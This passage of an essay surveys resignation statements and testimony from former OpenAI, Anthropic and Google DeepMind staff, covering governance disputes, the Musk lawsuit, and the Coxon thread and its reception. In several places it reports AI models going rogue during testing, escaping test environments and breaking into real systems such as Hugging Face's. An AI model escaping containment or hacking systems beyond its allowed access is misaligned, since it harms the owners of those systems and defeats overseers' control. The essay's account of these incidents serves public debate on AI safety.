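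Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, was more alarmed. In a January 2025 post, he called the race to AGI a gamble (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, and that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would have to keep up with others that cut corners. Nine months later, he wrote in *The New York Times* about Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. Altman had said this was possible because OpenAI had managed to reduce the serious mental health problems associated with the product, and Adler asked the company to prove it. OpenAI had just published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning in a given week, but Adler pointed out that a single set of figures can't show whether a problem is shrinking.

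David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 with an essay in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". He thought failures were inevitable under that approach and that the stakes grew as models became more capable (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). His example was OpenAI's failure to stop one of its own models from going rogue during testing. He said his colleagues are smart and try to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

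Robinson wanted the labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where no single human mistake should be able to cause a disaster. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" around releases of frontier models. The analogy works best for problems like controlling access and containing models under test, where engineers know what a failure looks like. It is weaker for alignment. Backup systems help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Unlike a reactor, a capable model might try to get past its safeguards, and a method that works on one might work on the next.

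OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it shelved the launch of its Astra model, which had failed the company's own safety tests. The decision is evidence that OpenAI takes test results into account before launching a model. But Robinson's main example happened during testing, before any launch decision, so holding back a release doesn't protect anyone from that kind of accident.

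Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic reply more broadly that more powerful models tend to follow users' intentions better, and they hope such models will help make future ones safe, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune adds that the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model deviates from what users want. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, has called it risky to race towards models that build their own successors.

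Brundage, Adler and Robinson reached similar conclusions, but not entirely independently. Brundage thanked the other two for comments on drafts of his post. He also thanked Altman, which suggests that OpenAI's leadership could accept what he wrote.

### Leaders could not be relied on

Krueger gave notice on 14 May 2024, before she knew that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. In her thread on 22 May, she said she shared their concerns and had others, including how OpenAI made and documented decisions and enforced its own policies, and how AI affected inequality, rights and the environment. She didn't accuse any individual. She warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them, and she didn't want people to treat concerns about present and future harms as competing.

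Ngo's message that November was milder still, and hardly an accusation. He wrote that he had many unanswered questions about the events of the past year, which had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world in the long run. He also thought it was hard for anyone to help prevent existential risks in a reliably positive way, and he included his own biases among the reasons.

Former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They concluded that no company could reliably govern itself under pressure to make a profit. Toner gave examples in a podcast interview, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

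Bret Taylor, the new chairman, and fellow board member Larry Summers rejected these claims in *The Economist*. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also said they found Altman "highly forthcoming". But the review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, which is roughly what Toner and McCauley said. *The New Yorker* found that the review never produced a written report, so the public can't check its reasoning.

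Later evidence mostly supports the two former board members on Altman's candour. *The New Yorker* reported that in many hours of briefings Altman never mentioned that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the review "was just kind of completely ignored". The magazine also obtained notes Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI. He had asked for a guarantee that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that got close to safe AGI first. He then found that the 2019 deal with Microsoft let the company block a merger with such a rival. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei's notes from the time are better evidence than the account he gave years later as the head of a rival company.

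Sutskever's memos to the board are the strongest evidence against relying on exit statements. One of them opens with a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behaviour, and the first item is "Lying". Yet in his farewell post, Sutskever wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe ..." (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He may have changed his mind in the six months between, but a reader of the post alone would not know that he had tried to remove Altman as chief executive.

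Some of this testimony is now under oath because Elon Musk, another OpenAI cofounder, filed a lawsuit claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders. In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Krueger, Ngo, Adler and Campbell, filed an amicus brief in the case, a document in which outsiders advise a court. At the time, OpenAI planned to take control of its business away from the nonprofit that had founded it. The twelve argued that this would break the company's central promise. They wrote that leaders had used nonprofit control to recruit people, and that a company run for shareholders would have little reason to honour the pledge to help a safer rival. Some former staff also signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

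OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain. On 5 May 2025 it dropped the plan to end nonprofit control, and said it had done so after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The former staff may have influenced the decision, but it is hard to say how much. In October 2025 the company completed a different restructuring. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board, so the twelve former staff got the formal nonprofit control they had asked for. But the nonprofit held only about 26% of the shares, and all but one of its board members also sat on the company's board, which they were meant to supervise.

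Jurors heard from Toner and McCauley at the trial in spring 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Campbell was one of three witnesses in a single day who suggested that OpenAI wasn't properly fulfilling its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati testified in a recording that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Murati has since founded a competing company, but few people were better placed to know, as she also briefly ran OpenAI while Altman was out.

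The verdict didn't settle whether any of them were right. Jurors answered only the questions about the time limit for suing, as shown by the verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). On 18 May, after two hours, they found that Musk had sued too late. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day. She dismissed his claims and, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. Musk said he would appeal.

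### Products and money bent research and conduct

Balaji had helped gather the internet data that OpenAI used to train its models. He resigned in August 2024 and explained his objections that October in *The New York Times* and in an essay on his website, the same week that Brundage announced his departure. Meyer (2024) covered both men in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and one of the tests is whether the copy harms the market for the original. Balaji argued that ChatGPT fails this test even when it doesn't repeat its sources word for word, because people can use its answers in place of them. He pointed to falling traffic at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data and that long-standing precedent protected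 this.

Balaji wasn't a lawyer, and his inside knowledge doesn't settle a legal question. The first court rulings split on his central point. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco decided cases against other AI companies. William Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and compared complaints about competition to complaining that schools teach children to write. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought many such lawsuits would succeed with better evidence, for much the same reason Balaji gave.

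Cunningham complained about research that OpenAI was reluctant to publish. In his parting message, he wrote that the economic research team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Wired reported the message in December 2025, citing sources who said OpenAI had become more guarded about work showing that AI could harm the economy. Jason Kwon told staff afterwards that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was itself putting AI into the world. Kwon described a company's interests fairly, but he came close to conceding Cunningham's point. A list of the studies that OpenAI decided not to release would be the best evidence, but outsiders don't have one.

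Hitzig resigned in February 2026 as OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. She and Cunningham had both worked on *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a large study of users' conversations, so she knew what people tell it. Tech Brew (2026) quotes her calling those conversations an "archive of human candor". OpenAI promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig compared the company to Facebook and expected the promises to weaken because advertising would create "strong incentives to override its own rules". She didn't accuse OpenAI of having already broken those rules. What happened to the 20% promise gives some reason to take her prediction seriously.

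Ryan Beiermeister's case differs from the resignations because OpenAI fired her. CNN (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, had opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, an allegation she called "absolutely false", and that the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Neither side has published evidence that would let outsiders judge who is right. Adler's essay shows that someone who wasn't fired could have similar doubts about the product, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI fired her.

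Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. She said that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight, and weapons that kill without human authorisation, "deserved more deliberation than they got". Michigan Public (2026) reports that she expressed "deep respect" for Altman and said her concern was more about the process than particular people. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This reply didn't address her main objection, which was to the haste. Altman had already publicly conceded that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement.

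## What have people leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind said?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI intending to be more careful, and for five years few Anthropic employees complained publicly when they left. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that former lab staff had aimed most of their criticism at OpenAI. That changed in 2026, though the year's first well-known resignation statement from Anthropic contained very little about the company.

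### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted his farewell letter on X on his last day, 9 February 2026. He later republished it on Substack, under the name mrinank, in the post *Why I Left Anthropic*. In a widely quoted line, he wrote, "The world is in peril." He said he meant "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one.

His criticism of Anthropic takes up part of one sentence. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society, and within the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't name any decision, product or person, or say that Anthropic had given in to the pressure. He praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions, and said he hoped to study poetry.

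Some journalists overstated what the letter said. The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, but Sharma described constant pressure rather than worsening pressure. CNN counted him among researchers "loudly ringing the alarm bell". Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* lists AI sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, among the crises he feared, but the letter lists it among the research topics he was proud of. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* has an equally alarming headline, but correctly notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving.

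Sharma wrote in a footnote that he had set out his concerns about the pressure in two internal documents, which he would like to share but couldn't because of confidentiality agreements. One was called "Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability". The title suggests he thought accountability could be better, but that is too little to treat as an allegation.

### Coxon's thread

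Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

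He wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said those at Anthropic understand them well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his prediction of superhuman systems that could soon "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He thought the final stage of this "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and that a solution might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he called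 on staff at the labs to rethink their work. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry, and that he called the labs' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it but did not call it fake.

The next day he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This is hard to reconcile with his flat statement that Anthropic isn't acting responsibly, unless he meant, as he seems to have, that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. On that reading, his thread was a judgement about strategy and didn't report any misconduct inside Anthropic.

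Reports disagree about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He told Mills that he left after four months, two months before equity there starts to vest. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) repeats a Daily Caller claim that he joined in July, and adds that some critics put his stay at six weeks. The Daily Wire, which ridiculed him, put it at five months at most. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese blog post, gives his starting date as May in its summary of his *New York Magazine* interview. May, unlike July, fits the four months Coxon described, so he almost certainly joined then. The headline of the Fortune article, which says that three years "at the lab" alarmed him, is wrong about Anthropic, because he spent most of those years at OpenAI.

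Four months is a short time to judge a company, but he gave up Anthropic equity by not staying two more months. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which stands to gain from any damage to Anthropic. That financial interest doesn't explain much about his accusations, because he accused OpenAI too.

In the *New York Magazine* interview, Coxon traced his decision to a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about plans for the coming year. He said some of those involved had given up on governments regulating in time and thought international cooperation even less likely. Researchers still had to supply the models with ideas, but he thought a model one or two generations away might produce equally good ones.

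### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied on X that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

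paddo counts Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among those who confirmed the thread, because he wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". This may not have been a reply at all. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* dates his remark only to that month, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders had been giving similar warnings days before Coxon posted. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, did say that week, in a personal capacity, that the industry needed to slow down.

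These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what lab staff believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate over ten years, whereas Coxon spoke of the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The number isn't unusual, though. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI.

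Many people still working at AI labs had also taken a public position before Coxon did. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment, employees of several frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They wanted the means to slow down, a much weaker request than a ban. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and cofounders of Anthropic. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories, Nolan more than 1,300 and The Next Web roughly 1,400. The counts probably differ because people kept signing.

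### Amodei's answer

In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that it had been the first lab to publish a framework for catastrophic risks.

Dario Amodei went much further. On 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the next day told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to paddo, the essay opens with two of Coxon's concerns. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The other is an incident during testing that summer, when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

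Amodei and Coxon disagree about the remedy and about who should decide on it. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", while Coxon thought a temporary halt to capability gains might be necessary. In September Amodei had Anthropic set its own pace, with outside evaluators invited to watch. Coxon thought a large part of the problem was that a private company was making that decision.

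paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair on 13 September but not by late November, when Anthropic had delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei has also moved towards Coxon on the second point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that a sequel to the essay sets out five things AI legislation should include. Anthropic can still reverse anything it does voluntarily, which is the best reason to prefer a law.

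Coxon's own proposal was thin. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon left the public frightened and with no idea what to do. Coxon had a request for lab staff and a possible measure for governments, but little for anyone else. He more or less admitted this to *New York Magazine*, describing his plan as not wanting to take part, resigning, telling people, and then having no idea.

### Politicians and the Pentagon

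Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though paddo wrote that he was already drafting one. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set up oversight of advanced models.

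Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the thread as a "doom loop" and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. The Pentagon was then in court with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and Michael said that week that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

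David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's stock market listing paused until someone had investigated "the whistleblower". Coxon hadn't alleged anything illegal, so it is unclear what an investigation would have covered. The listing went ahead in November.

According to HRD America's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'*, Congress hadn't passed federal AI legislation when Coxon resigned, and the White House favoured a voluntary scheme in which companies would assess some of their own models. None of the bills or proposals above had become law by early December, when Amodei was still arguing about what a law should contain.

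### Why did this one spread?

Coxon's first post had 115 million views within a day and 169 million by 13 September. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter had drawn about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Several news reports wrongly treated these view counts as numbers of people.

paddo credits Coxon's colleagues. When Leike left OpenAI, its leaders thanked him and defended the company. This time people with senior jobs at the company said the critic was right. The timing fits, because Hubinger's reply came less than an hour and a half after Coxon's first post, judging by the numbers X assigns to posts, which encode the time. Amodei's agreement can't have mattered much, since most of the views came before it.

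Lichtenberg gives more weight to public mood. Polls in February and March 2026 showed opinion turning against data centres, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them rapidly. I expect this to make people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, but much of the opposition is about electricity bills, which have little to do with extinction.

The hacks that summer seem a more likely cause. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems.

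Sceptics suspected a campaign. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day. There was some coordination, but it can't explain the size of the audience. Hinton, Balaji, Hitzig and Robinson also gave their reasons through major publications, and none of them drew a comparable audience.

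Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering possibility, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so they repeat it, whether or not it is true. A chance event, such as which accounts share a post first, can start the process. Mowshowitz instead used the term preference cascade, which means that people reveal what they already thought once others have done so. An observer can learn nothing about the original claim from an availability cascade, but can at least learn from a preference cascade what people had privately believed. The July letter suggests that a preference cascade describes the lab staff, who had held these views before the thread, though an availability cascade may well describe the wider public.

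Coxon's message differed from the earlier ones, though all these explanations depend on it being much the same, and Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical". Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone within a few years and that its makers knew it. Leike wrote about one company's priorities and its treatment of his team, and Sharma barely made a claim. Three posts are too few to show how much each factor contributed, but the plainness of Coxon's message probably mattered more than people have recognized.

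### Lambert's objection

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of lab staff share his views. Lambert disagrees with those views and thinks complete extinction is so unlikely that it "isn't worth discussing". He would rather people debated biological threats or AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure.

Lambert's main argument concerns recursive self-improvement, which he expects to bring real but diminishing gains. He calls this "lossy self-improvement". Today's models are superhuman in some areas, such as mathematics, and already speed up AI research. Lab staff infer that models will keep improving themselves until they are superhuman at everything relevant. Lambert thinks this inference underrates the human bottlenecks in building models and allocating resources. He also thinks models remain weak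 at intuition and creativity.

He also questions how reliable the staff are as witnesses. Many of them bet on AI early and have been right repeatedly, but that doesn't make their next forecast right. They work among people who agree with them, with what he calls "a religious energy". This weakens the argument based on Hubinger's and Marks's replies, because colleagues who joined a company for the same reasons and talk to each other every day aren't independent sources.

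Lambert's own estimate of extinction, however, is no better supported than Hubinger's. He also concedes that the labs don't watch their models closely enough, and that OpenAI sometimes didn't learn of its models' hacks for weeks. One of his readers replied that the Hugging Face incident had already shown a serious loss of control without any self-improvement. That seems right, although losing control of a model for some weeks is far less serious than extinction.

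### Distrust as a reason to race

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh resigned about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), which is dated 26 November and was updated on 1 December. In the letter, Zarkesh explains resigning after no longer feeling confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

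Zarkesh argued that if Anthropic's staff believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. In this account, Anthropic at first wondered whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh also argued that staff have a motive to keep distrusting competitors, because this strategy depends on that distrust. For people who think of themselves as altruists, Zarkesh wrote, becoming less cynical about others "means becoming less comfortable with your own actions".

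Zarkesh said competition had led Anthropic to drop safety policies, and gave two examples. Anthropic removed a commitment to unilaterally pause capabilities work under certain conditions. It also backed out of a plan to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it doesn't store business customers' data. Outsiders can check both changes, but the motives are harder to check. The larger claim, that Anthropic has sped up the race overall, depends on what OpenAI, Google and Chinese labs would have done without Anthropic, which nobody knows.

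Two other people who left describe the same distrust. Coxon told Mills that there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". Jeff Wu worked at OpenAI for six years, including on its Superalignment team, then joined and later left Anthropic. According to 不懂经, he told *New York Magazine* that OpenAI plays down the most extreme risks and stresses the benefits, while Anthropic stresses the danger and needs its competitors to be villains. Both companies conclude that they should build more powerful AI.

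Anthropic's suspicion of OpenAI has some basis, even if Anthropic also has a motive for it, because former OpenAI staff and board members have given sworn and written evidence that its leadership was hard to trust. Zarkesh would reply that OpenAI is now taking real steps. It recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Labs normally keep this measure secret, and sharing it could help them agree on a pace. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", while admitting that OpenAI might favour the measure for competitive reasons and that it only roughly indicates how much harm a model can do. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's good example may have little effect on labs it doesn't talk to.

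*New York Magazine* interviewed eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for its article of 5 October. Not all of them left because of the AI race. One objected to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, worried that arguments about AI bias now and extinction later draw attention away from the economic upheaval in between. Kokotajlo described the labs' reasoning as a kind of moral debt, in which they gather power now and promise to do good with it later. Brundage has founded AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies so that they don't assess themselves.

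### Google DeepMind

Former Google DeepMind staff have published far less. Mills writes that researchers, particularly from Google, have resigned over safety, presumably after their shares had vested, but she names none of them. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) covered the Right to Warn letter, the best-known criticism involving DeepMind staff in this period. The letter concerned the whole industry and gives no reason for Ramana Kumar's own departure from DeepMind.

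The lifetime ban on criticism that Sofia Liguori decided to ignore may explain some of the silence.
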